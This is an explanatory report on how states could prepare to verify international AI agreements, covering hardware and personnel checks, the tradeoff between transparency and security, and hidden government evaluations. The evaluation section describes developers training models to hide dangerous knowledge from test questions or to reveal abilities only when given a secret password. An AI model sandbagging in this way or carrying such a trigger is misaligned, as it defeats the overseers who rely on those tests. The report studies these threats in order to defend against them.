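# Preparing to verify AI agreements: what states can do alone, what they must do together, and in what order

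## What must exist before an AI agreement can be checked

Verification is any process by which one party to an agreement assesses whether another is keeping it. Here the parties are states, and the rules they might agree on cover how governments and companies on their territory build and use advanced artificial intelligence. Much of the vocabulary comes from arms control and computer security. The *Prover* is the state showing that it complies, and the *Verifier* is the state checking. In a mutual agreement, each state is both. A *verification regime* is the full set of rules, equipment, people and institutions used for checking.

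No verification regime exists yet for large-scale AI. There are a few demonstrations, some commercial hardware that could serve the purpose, and a growing number of proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the contents of eight detailed proposals and notes that a single source lists up to a hundred separate policies. Two works supply most of the framework. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a research group at the University of Oxford, ask which kinds of agreement states could verify. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examine how the checking might work.

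Nobody in this literature promises certainty, and arms control never had it either. Harack and colleagues cite US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" while defending a missile treaty he thought verifiable enough. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses a more suitable standard than certainty, counting as verification whatever makes one party justifiably more confident that another is following the rules.

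### Why a state may refuse limits it cannot check

Suppose two rival states consider a simple rule. Each will declare every training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a fixed size, and will test the resulting model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely. Negotiators could state the size in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of the computation. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations.

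A state that keeps the rule loses time and may have to delay a product. If the other state trains in secret, the honest state falls behind and may gain little safety. As Baker and colleagues point out, a badly secured model that helps terrorists or escapes control can do damage everywhere, so the careful state has weakened its own industry and still faces the hazard from its rival's model.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would rather both comply than neither, but each fears being the only one to comply. When the game repeats, cooperation can hold if each player can detect cheating and respond to it. The sooner a state detects a breach and responds, the less the other state gains from cheating.

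States sometimes sign agreements they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. They held back from the Chemical Weapons Convention for decades, until negotiators had solved the verification problem. Harack and colleagues use the two treaties to argue that states demand more verification when a hidden breach could do more damage. They expect states to demand a lot of it for AI, which is a forecast about what governments will come to believe. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese, American and European contributors, makes the more modest claim that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China, the two states that matter most, can cooperate.

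### Declared and undeclared computing

Most proposals check computing hardware, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. In their proposal, owners and users of big clusters first declare what they have and what they did with it. The verifier then has to establish that the declared computing complies with the rules and that none went undeclared.

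Each half contains two problems. A declaration may be false, so the Verifier must confirm that the training run happened as described. Or it may be true and still describe something forbidden, such as a model that never had its required tests. On the undeclared side, a state might run secret work on a cluster it has declared, or own a cluster that other states don't know about.

The split is useful because it shows where the regime is weakest. A state that wants to cheat will pick the route where detection is least likely, so the regime's chance of catching it is roughly the chance on that route. If a regime had a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster (invented figures), the state would build the hidden cluster, and the regime would have about a 20 per cent chance of catching it, however good its other checks were. Baker and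 colleagues acknowledge that a state could also combine smaller violations on several routes. They suggest setting the threshold for each check lower than the threshold in the rule, for instance at half.

Hidden clusters are hard to rule out because showing that nothing else exists is much harder than showing that something does. But chips are finite, so the more of the known supply a Verifier can account for in permitted work, the less remains for anything else. Secret chip production would make this count wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one tool for this accounting, which estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to trusted servers at known places. States could test such tools through export controls well before any treaty needs them.

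Even perfect accounting only establishes that a state kept the rule as written. Whether the rule makes anyone safer depends on the evaluations behind it, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, says in its *Summary* (2026) that the science of evaluations is at an early stage and that AI capabilities are still outpacing the testers.

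### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers, three that are technical and three that rely on people. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could handle all four problems on its own if fully built, so a regime with several layers has backups.

**Chip features.** Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log and sign a record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets code run on data that the machine's operator cannot read, and attests which code ran. Some AI chips already have versions of both. But a Prover holds the chips in its own buildings, and the Verifier may distrust the company that made them. Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading firms, and a flaw in the silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million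 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A **network tap** is an *off-chip device* (verification hardware placed outside the AI chip) that records traffic between chips or servers, which the Verifier checks for discrepancies with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version for the boundary of a data centre. The Verifier captures all traffic in and out, timestamps it and reduces it to hashes (short strings computed from the data). The Prover must later show, on request, that its declared workloads match those hashes. Engineers could fit some taps to existing machines, but to record all traffic between individual chips, they would have to redesign proprietary hardware right beside the chip.

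**Analog sensors** measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. If a cluster uses more power than its declared work needs, something else may be running. Sensor readings cannot show whether the cluster actually did the declared work, so trusted chips would also re-run random segments of it and compare the results. Measurements taken from outside a chip give only an estimate of what it is doing, and a small secret workload could fall within the margin of error.

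**Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.** A large violation needs many people, and some of them are likely to reveal it, deliberately or by accident. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini, and they probably leave out the staff who build and maintain the data centres. Formal programmes could protect and reward employees who report violations, verifiers could interview staff about a narrow, agreed set of topics, and intelligence agencies could keep gathering information as they do now. All three methods have precedents and need no new technology, so they are the closest to ready. They work less well against a small, loyal, closely watched team, and automating AI research may reduce the number of people a violation requires.

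The two main sources disagree about how much verification should rely on people. Baker and colleagues treat each personnel layer as a possible assurance on its own, though its strength is unclear. Harack and colleagues doubt that a high-stakes agreement can rely on such methods, because a Prover can keep the Verifier away from anyone who has seen evidence of a violation. The second view seems safer for planning. Personnel methods can start early and make other cheating riskier, but nobody knows how often they would catch a determined state.

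Estimates for the technical layers differ in a similar way. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy off-chip devices in perhaps as little as several months of focused effort, though they grant that the cost and time of doing so at scale are open questions. Baker and colleagues expect that both chip features and off-chip devices will remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. These estimates are compatible if a working device takes months but one that can survive attack by a state requires that further research. A regime with small margins of error might also need a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data centre, which means manufacturing and installing millions of them.

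### The transparency-security tradeoff

Information that proves compliance may also expose secrets. This *transparency-security tradeoff* shapes nearly every design choice in the field. An inspector who counts warheads at a military base also learns about the base. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspections revealed about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

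Harack and colleagues say that how bad the tradeoff is depends on three things: how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond what it needs, and how much the other side's spies already know. By these criteria, a walk through a data centre is fairly harmless, because a visitor sees racks, cables and the layout of the building. The chips' contents are much more sensitive, because they include the model, its training data and the code, which companies and militaries guard most closely. Locations can also be sensitive if an army comes to regard its AI chips as part of its strength.

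When both sides rely on a device, the Verifier needs assurance that it reports accurately, which arms controllers call *authentication*, and the Prover needs assurance that it leaks no secrets, which they call *certification*. A device that one side built alone will tend to fail one of these tests.

Cryptography may ease the tradeoff in a way unavailable to Cold War negotiators. In the scheme Harack and colleagues propose, the Prover's hardware produces *cryptographic commitments* while it works, which are short strings that each fix a piece of data without revealing it. Later the Prover takes the data to a shared verification data centre, which the parties build, inspect and guard together. Machines there confirm that the data match the commitments and run the Verifier's tests, and only the results leave the building. The Verifier also has secrets to protect, because a test for knowledge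 of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a Prover who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them.

Parts of this already work between cooperating parties. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. All three wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it provides little evidence of how the approach would fare against an opponent with a national cyber force. Harack thinks the approach could operate at scale today for commercial models, but he would not trust current confidential computing with state secrets. MIRI likewise warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

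### Watching alone and preparing alone

*Unilateral verification* means observing another state without its cooperation. Wasil and colleagues list methods that include satellite and infrared imagery, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. They also describe how a state could evade each one, for example by burying a data centre, pumping its heat into a lake, or putting it inside a power plant.

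Until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, states verified every agreement on nuclear weapons by watching from a distance. Rules about computation are harder to verify this way because the same chips can do almost any job. A satellite can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not whether the machines inside are forecasting the weather or training a banned model. Spies might find out, but not reliably, and a government that reveals what they found may also reveal how they found it. Harack and colleagues therefore give unilateral verification a supporting role in regulating AI, mainly to catch incomplete declarations.

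A *unilateral step* is preparation that one state can carry out without another state's consent or help, such as training its own specialists in chip security. This training involves no foreign data centre, but it may still prepare for cooperative verification, since those specialists might later inspect equipment alongside foreign colleagues. A *joint step* achieves its purpose only if two or more states take part. Whether a state can prepare alone is a separate question from whether it can verify alone, so evidence that satellites cannot verify an AI treaty does not show that a state must wait for partners before it prepares.

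### Which agreements look verifiable, and when

Harack and colleagues rate six example agreements twice, first as if states implemented them today and then assuming five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
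| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources | Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

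"Political limitations" means that the sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable. Preparation changes little in the top half of the table, where the agreements resemble older ones on civilian nuclear energy or pooled industry. It matters most for the regulation of data centres, which includes the rule about declaring training runs and is the only entry that changes from a plain no to a plain yes. Weapons agreements remain difficult to verify because weapons move around and armies will not open them to inspection.

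These ratings are expert judgements that Harack and colleagues based on a literature review and informal conversations across disciplines. No one has tested a full regime of the kind the "yes" for data centres depends on. The ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that agreements may have to cover military and intelligence uses. These assumptions guard against some kinds of optimism, but not against a flaw in the cryptographic scheme that only an attack would reveal. The RAND layers are also expert judgements, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, in a paper that had not been through formal peer review.

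The 2026 publications have not replaced the table. In April 2026, Harack still thought that a robust system would take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking, but offered no new ratings. The five years in the table are also years of effort, so waiting until 2030 will not complete them. Baker and colleagues reported that, as of early 2025, most of the specific research problems were receiving little or no work. The dedicated funding they could identify was $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in general.

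## Deciding which steps to take alone and which together

A government preparing for an AI agreement may have no partner yet, so it needs to know what it can do alone. Harack and colleagues divide the useful work into four groups: research and development, actions any institution can take, actions a state takes alone, and actions states take together.

Their research category covers seven directions, including finding out whether confidential computing can withstand very sophisticated cyber attacks, building network hardware that produces cryptographic commitments, and drawing up a roadmap to a shared verification data centre. The actions open to any institution, whether a company, university or government, include developing verification tools in the open, writing evaluations and *meta-evaluations* (tests of whether an evaluation measures what it claims to), and offering bug bounties, which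 pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A state acting on its own should build domestic expertise, develop its own evaluations and keep parts of them secret, support standards that work across borders, and avoid putting AI data centres beside sensitive military equipment. The three cooperative policies are tracking AI chips and the equipment that makes them, giving academics and civil society room to discuss verification across borders, and following developments while sharing information with trusted partners.

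In their closing chapter, Harack and colleagues regroup this work into five unilateral actions and three cooperative ones. Research, open standards and bug bounties move to the unilateral group because any one institution can support them. They say that, as a general rule, states must develop the structure and infrastructure of verification together and make their other preparations alone.

A government could start on some of the policies recommended in the cooperative group without asking any other state. It could collect data on chips, even if it keeps the data to itself for now, allow academics to meet, and monitor the debate. Harack and colleagues say that each policy can begin with one state or a few. Some of the work that does need a rival's participation, such as building a shared data centre or manufacturing chips together, is listed under research as something to explore. So the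 four groups are a good list of what to do and who might do it, but they don't show when another state's consent becomes necessary.

### Three questions for sorting a step

A planner can find that point by asking three things about each step:

1. Must a rival rely on the result?
2. Does the step need access to a rival's sites or secrets?
3. Is the step worth its cost if no agreement follows?

A yes on reliance or access usually makes a step joint. The question about cost helps to decide whether to start now.

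Whether a state can take a step alone depends partly on whether a rival must trust the result. If only the state itself will use the result, as with a training course for its own engineers, no rival has to trust it. A rival will want to know what is inside a sensor in its own data centre, but it doesn't always have to help build the technology it relies on. Anyone can study a published encryption method and try to break it, so one state could propose a method and another could adopt it after its own tests.

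Advanced chips, by contrast, are hard to check once they are made. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. Nor can anyone prove that a chip destroyed for inspection was identical to the one that will be used. Engineers can reliably image much simpler, single-layer chips made with older processes. A rival therefore has to take part earlier in making products that are harder to check when finished.

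A state needs a rival's permission to inspect its sites, but not to photograph them by satellite. It can take some other steps alone, but they work less well that way. Baker and colleagues note that a state could run a whistleblower programme aimed at a rival's employees without that rival's help, but it would lose the regular meetings with staff that make such a programme effective.

Negotiations may fail, so steps that are also useful at home are safer investments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that many verification methods would also help a government regulate its own companies. Baker and colleagues give the example of a small, heavily checked operating system for AI clusters, which would help protect models from theft even if no treaty ever used it.

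Companies will pay for some of this anyway, as they already have for confidential computing. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind Harack and colleagues' report, does not expect industry to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. That leaves governments to fund protection against a hostile state that controls the building where the equipment is kept.

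A step that would be wasted without an agreement may still be worth starting early if it takes a long time to complete. Engineers began developing the verification equipment for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty years before the two sides signed it. A government can treat such work as insurance and decide how much it is willing to lose if no agreement is reached.

### Authentication and certification

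The question about reliance is hardest to answer for equipment, as nuclear inspection shows. An inspector might use a radiation detector to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. Detailed readings could reveal something about the warhead's design, so the host wants the detector to show only a yes or a no. But the less the detector shows, the more the inspector has to trust what happens inside it.

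A detector built by the host lacks authentication: the inspector can't be sure its reports are true, because the host could have made it light up green for a container with no warhead in it. A detector built by the inspector lacks certification: the host can't be sure it leaks nothing, because it could secretly store the detailed readings for later study. Either side could also create these problems by altering the detector while holding it, whether the inspector takes it home to examine it or the host keeps it between visits.

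Goodwill between engineers doesn't solve this problem, because each government must also convince its own security services. Harack and colleagues report that American and Soviet technical teams jointly created and tested nuclear verification mechanisms. They suggest that rival states do the same for AI, or develop the verification technology in public.

For devices in AI data centres, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one design, as simple as possible and open to inspection. To certify the devices, the Prover could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. It could also keep them off the internet. This would stop the devices from sending secrets to the Verifier and the Verifier from sending one command to many devices at once, an ability that could make sabotage easier. To authenticate the devices, the Verifier could buy from suppliers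 it trusts, seal them in enclosures that show signs of tampering, and inspect some of the enclosures at random.

These measures partly work against each other, because a supplier that the Verifier trusts is likely to be one that the Prover suspects. Random sampling is also unlikely to catch tampering when very few devices are altered. If the Prover takes apart 500 of 10,000 devices, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered device when the Verifier has altered 100, but only a 5 per cent chance when the Verifier has altered one. Harack and colleagues warn that sampling fails when a single modified part is enough to get inside a secure area, as it might be in a cluster full of unencrypted data. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to watch the devices being made. No one has yet shown that the whole set of precautions would work between rival states.

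### Working through a network tap

Suppose a state wants a future agreement to include network taps, which are devices that record traffic between machines. It first has to decide where to put them.

Taps on the links between individual chips would capture the most data, but those links carry on the order of a terabyte per second through proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and follow more open specifications, but a tap there would miss whatever happens inside each server. Even at that rate, storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep a random sample, process the data as they arrive, or both.

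One state can study all of this on its own machines. It can also work on what may be the hardest part, showing from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Research on it needs no foreign site, and no rival has to trust a prototype. The work may also help domestically, since related technology could strengthen the encryption between servers. The state can then install the taps in one of its own data centres and ask its intelligence agencies to break them. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots first, then attacks by world-class experts, then manufacturing, because organisations have limited time for the later stages.

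This work gives the state a well-tested proposal, but its rival may reject it. The rival's engineers will want to examine the design and change it. They will also have to settle how to handle encrypted traffic, because the chips that analyse the tapped traffic can't read it without the key. Baker and colleagues suggest confining the keys to chips that the Prover oversees, but only the Prover can decide whether that is safe enough.

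States have to manufacture and install the taps together, for the reasons already given. Installation also requires inspectors to go inside the data centre and check that data cannot leave the machines by a route that bypasses the tap. Taps made for a rival's buildings would have little use if the talks failed, so it makes sense to delay mass production until the rival has accepted a design.

Harack and colleagues raise, as a question for research, whether the two sides could avoid joint manufacture by each building its own tap and attaching it to the same cable. Both taps would produce cryptographic commitments to the same traffic, and only the Prover's would keep a readable copy. A third tap, from a country that both sides find credible, could help raise an alarm if the commitments didn't match. The Verifier would then trust its own tap and wouldn't have to trust the Prover's. This would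 reduce the joint work, but the Verifier's tap would still be reading the Prover's traffic, so the Prover would still have to certify it, and installation would still need consent.

### Sorting the main steps

The table applies the three questions to eleven steps. "Doubtful" marks an answer that depends on how a state carries out the step.

| Step | Must a rival rely on it? | Needs a rival's sites or secrets? | Worth it without an agreement? | Alone or together, and why |
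|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train specialists | No | No | Yes | Alone: they can also secure domestic AI systems |
| Research and prototype devices | No | No | Often | Alone: nobody else has to trust a prototype |
| Keep AI data centres away from weapons sites | No | No | Doubtful | Alone: the main benefit is easier inspection later |
| Write private evaluations | Doubtful | No | Yes | Alone to write, together to run on a rival's model |
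| Publish an open standard and pay for flaws in it | Yes | No | Often | Doubtful: one state can publish, but a rival must choose to adopt |
| Track AI chips | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful: alone for chips at home, together for a count that others believe |
| Hold technical talks | No | No | Yes, if cheap | Together, though one state can make room for them |
| Run joint trials of equipment | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Together: each side has to see the equipment work |
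| Manufacture and install network taps | Yes | Yes | No | Together: both sides must accept the same devices |
| Inspect declared data centres | Yes | Yes | No | Together: the host must open its doors |
| Build a shared verification data centre | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Together: both sides' secrets will be inside |

Private evaluations are the most awkward step to classify. A state has good reason to write them alone and keep the questions secret. But a rival will not run an unknown program on its most valuable model without assurance that, for example, a supposed test for biological weapons knowledge isn't copying the model's design. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output to something like "pass" or "fail" and barring the test from reading individual parts of the model. Harack and colleagues suggest using public evaluations as a reference that both sides could use to check the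 hidden ones. A state that writes its tests without considering how a rival could accept them may be able to use them only domestically.

Chip tracking is hard to classify as a unilateral or joint step for a different reason. A government can count the chips on its territory by itself and use the count for export controls or planning. But a rival has no reason to believe the count until it can check the number, so chip tracking starts as a unilateral step and becomes a joint one.

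### Can access replace unfinished technology?

All this assumes that a lot of research has to come before cooperation, which Scher and Thiergart challenge. They accept that many ideal technical solutions don't exist yet, but argue that greater physical access can often substitute for them. If they are right, states could do less research first and more of the work jointly from the start.

Their clearest example is finding out where AI chips are. The high-tech method estimates each chip's location from its reply times. It requires much better protection against tampering, because someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the reply. In the low-tech method, inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. States could start that almost at once.

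Access can also help verify a rule against large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre divided into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to everything outside it. The slow connection is enough for a trained model to answer questions in text, but not for the groups to exchange the much larger updates needed to train a big model together. Inspectors would have to check the wiring and keep monitoring it, but they would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

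Both examples work because the inspectors are checking physical things. Rules about what a computer is doing are much harder to inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that a human inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Limiting the connections avoids this difficulty for one rule, but it would not show whether a model had passed its safety tests or whether the tested model was the one in use. To re-run a sample of the declared work, the states would still need computers that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

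They also say the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research. The work they list to start early includes secure processors attached to AI chips, mutually trusted data centres, chips that can run models but not train them, and better protection of models against theft. One state could begin much of this alone. Their report therefore supports using access in place of some technology, but gives little support for postponing the research.

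Access is also politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and MIRI's summary of their work says inspections would need "a tighter and more detailed agreement" among the participants. There could also be many sites to inspect. If developers can spread a training run over many places, inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. The host also has to guard against the inspectors themselves, which hosts in nuclear arms control have done partly by escorting them at all times.

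The objection does change what a state should prepare first for a simple agreement on counting chips or limiting connections. Such an agreement could begin with inspectors while engineers continue to work on secure devices, and the inspectors could visit less often once seals and sensors were in place. A state can prepare for that alone by training inspectors and escorts and rehearsing visits at its own data centres. For an agreement about what models can do or how developers trained them, more visits won't make up for missing tools, so the research still has to come first.

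## National groundwork: expertise, research, private tests and the siting of data centres

A government that starts work alone mainly needs a team that understands AI computing, a research programme, its own tests for AI models, a policy on where data centres go, and records of its chips. The team comes first, because officials without technical staff can't judge research proposals or write a useful test. But the government should set its siting policy and start keeping records before the research is finished, because data centres are hard to move and old chip sales are hard to trace.

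### A team that understands the machines

A verification team needs people who know how engineers run one training job across thousands of chips, how attackers break secure hardware, and how inspectors work at a site whose owner distrusts them. The American think tank IFP wrote in 2026 that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical methods for verifying AI. IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI research.

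Because there are so few specialists to hire, a government would have to train most of its own. It could recruit chip designers, security researchers and former arms inspectors, and have them practise together in domestic data centres. IFP also recommends placing government staff inside AI companies, where they would see research projects and internal uses of models.

The US body closest to this role is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until recently. It assesses the safety of AI models for the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million, a figure from an earlier proposal for 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per employee, including any equipment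 and contracts the budget covers. At that rate, a verification team of 20 would cost about $9 million a year, nearly all of CAISSI's current budget.

Such a team would be useful even without a treaty. It could advise on export controls, help companies protect their models from theft, and tell the government whether a company's account of its own technology is plausible.

High turnover is an early sign of failure. The US government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. An exercise would test a team's ability more directly. A friendly company could hide a forbidden training run among its ordinary work for the team to find. If the team keeps missing such runs, it isn't ready for a state that is seriously trying to deceive it.

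Rules that protect a team's secrets can also cut it off from people it may later need to work with. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* describes a bill that would expand the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency. The bill would also deny intelligence funding to universities with specified ties to Chinese entities, and to national laboratories that do not restrict access by nationals of designated countries. A House committee had approved it, but it was not yet law. The restrictions may make sense for weapons research, but a laboratory that wanted to test a sensor alongside Chinese engineers might have to choose between the test and the funding.

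### A research list with finish lines

Harack and colleagues name seven research directions. Baker and colleagues list eleven open problems under their three technical layers, and add that the field needs funding, pilot programmes and attacks by skilled testers. The two lists overlap heavily, so the table merges them. It also describes what would count as success on each problem.

| Problem | A finished result would be |
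|---|---|
| Knowing what a chip ran | A protocol that identifies the code on a chip and locates the model and data, even when the operator tries to disguise them |
| Security features inside chips | Open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection that expert attackers fail to break and leading chipmakers adopt |
| Checking a chip against its design | A method that compares a scan of the chip with the design files, or a way for the manufacturer to prove it followed the rules without revealing trade secrets |
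| Network taps | A tap that keeps up with the traffic and produces commitments, and software that can show from its records that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Re-running samples of work | A test that catches code or data planted to make a false declaration pass |
| Power and heat sensors | Suitable sensors, and a model that predicts a declared job's power use closely enough to expose extra work |
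| Machines that both sides trust | Tamper-proof server enclosures, a small cluster that both sides can guard, and a plan for monitoring a shared building without creating new leaks |
| Checking the tests themselves | A procedure that lets a Prover confirm that a hidden test does only what the Verifier claims |
| Electricity records | A calculation that shows whether a grid could be feeding a hidden data centre, without revealing the grid's details |
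| Military computing | A data centre built in containers, with evidence that inspectors can check it while learning little else about the armed forces |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof that a large training run followed a rule, which reveals nothing else about the run and costs little enough to use |

Baker and colleagues state several of their problems so that success is easy to recognise, such as checking whether a scanned chip layout matches the code that describes its design. Harack and colleagues mostly pose questions, so the criteria for success on electricity, military computing and zero-knowledge proofs are inferred from those questions. Harack and colleagues think major advances in zero-knowledge proofs could transform the whole field. The list has little on whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence work, partly because Baker and colleagues' paper is unclassified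 and its table omits those layers' open problems.

A research target is more useful if it is numerical. To use invented figures, suppose a declared job should draw 40 megawatts and the prediction may be wrong by 5 per cent in either direction. Then 2 megawatts of secret work could go unnoticed, enough to run 2,000 chips at about a kilowatt each. A government that funds work on power sensors should therefore decide how small a hidden workload it needs to detect, and fund research until the error is small enough to do so.

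DARPA, the US military's research agency, is already funding work on a similar problem. UA.News' *DARPA to allocate $1.83 million to measure AI energy consumption* describes E-CALC, a two-year project to estimate the energy that AI systems use at each stage, from processing data to everyday use. The project aims to improve efficiency, so its researchers can assume that operators want an accurate answer. A Verifier would have to handle operators who deliberately waste power during declared work so that later secret work doesn't stand out.

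Hardware is a large part of the cost. IFP puts a single advanced AI server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes at tens of millions. Few university groups could afford that, so IFP proposes shared test sites where researchers could tamper with verification equipment and try to break it. Some problems need less money. For example, a funder could offer a prize for a way to tell from a cluster's power readings what kind of job it is running. A prize would suit this problem because the goal is clear and the funder pays only for a solution.

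Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres verifiable, to a politically workable standard, in about a year. They estimate that more robust systems covering more computing would take one to three years of intense effort. They say the technology is already broadly available and expect the political and logistical work to be the hard part. If they are right, a government in a hurry should start with equipment it can buy and test against attacks now, and treat developing entirely new chips as a longer project.

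Such research can also help protect models from theft and make data centres cheaper to run. A programme is going wrong if it keeps producing prototypes that no independent team has tried to defeat.

### Tests that developers have not seen

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. It writes questions that only an expert could answer and treats a high score as a warning. If the government publishes the questions, a developer can train the model to give wrong or evasive answers to them. The score falls, but the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. A rival state under an agreement could do the same and would have a stronger motive to do so.

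Publication can also spoil a test by accident. Developers train models on huge collections of text, and if the test's questions and answers get into that text, the model may repeat them from memory. The score is then a poor measure of how the model would handle a new problem.

One remedy is to publish part of the test and hide the rest. If the two parts are equally hard, a model that hasn't been specially trained for the test should do about equally well on both. A model that answers 10 per cent of the public questions correctly and 60 per cent of the hidden ones (again, invented figures) has probably been specially trained on the public part. The public questions let outsiders see what kind of test it is, and the hidden ones make it harder to prepare for. The comparison stops working once the hidden questions leak, so the government has to keep writing new ones and limit how many people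 see them.

A developer might train a model to reveal an ability only when a prompt contains a secret password. Such a model would look harmless on both public and hidden questions. Harack and colleagues recommend that states also develop ways to examine training data and the exchanges between models and their users. The training data might show that the developer taught the model to respond to the password, and the exchanges might show someone entering it.

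The US government already has experience with hidden test data. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, began in July 2026. Volunteers submit AI models, and NIST tests them on undisclosed data in an isolated environment. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't show how the method would work on a rival's secret model.

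CAISSI has also supported a published test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI released the test, DualChem, in October to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Publishing such a test makes it easier for other countries to examine and perhaps adopt it, but developers can also prepare for any questions that are public.

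Secrecy makes results harder for others to accept. A foreign government can't tell whether hidden questions measure a real danger, whether the graders were fair, or whether the testers chose questions that would embarrass a competitor. A good public record would help reassure it, but CAISI's has weakened. According to ABC News, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more attention and money.

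A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish the method, the scores and the margin of error. It can also let independent domestic experts read the questions under a secrecy agreement, and release some evaluations in full, which the next section covers.

Private tests help a government decide which models to buy and which need safeguards. They mainly require experts' time, and keep requiring it because leaked questions need replacing. A widening gap between scores on the public and hidden questions suggests that developers are training for the public ones. If models that passed the hidden part turn out to be dangerous in use, the test is failing.

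### Where to put data centres

An inspector who visits a data centre on a missile base may learn something about the missiles, so the host may refuse the visit even if it has nothing to hide about its AI work. Harack and colleagues recommend that states start now to keep AI data centres away from advanced weapons and from the places that make or maintain them, and that they do so as widely as they reasonably can. They point out that the superpowers had to inspect specific sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

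The policy is much easier to carry out before a data centre is built than afterwards. A large data centre needs a great deal of electricity, and IFP cites a US Department of Energy review that put the time from first plans to operation for a new transmission line at roughly a decade on average. If moving a data centre required a new line, a government that discovered the problem during negotiations could wait about that long for the new site.

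Local opposition may instead push governments towards land that the military already owns and guards. IFP reports that a large majority of Americans oppose having an AI data centre in their area, and that at least dozens of projects were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. It proposes special industrial zones in communities that volunteer for them, with federal agencies judging each site on its energy supply, security and environmental suitability. The agencies could easily add distance from weapons facilities to these criteria while the sites are still under discussion.

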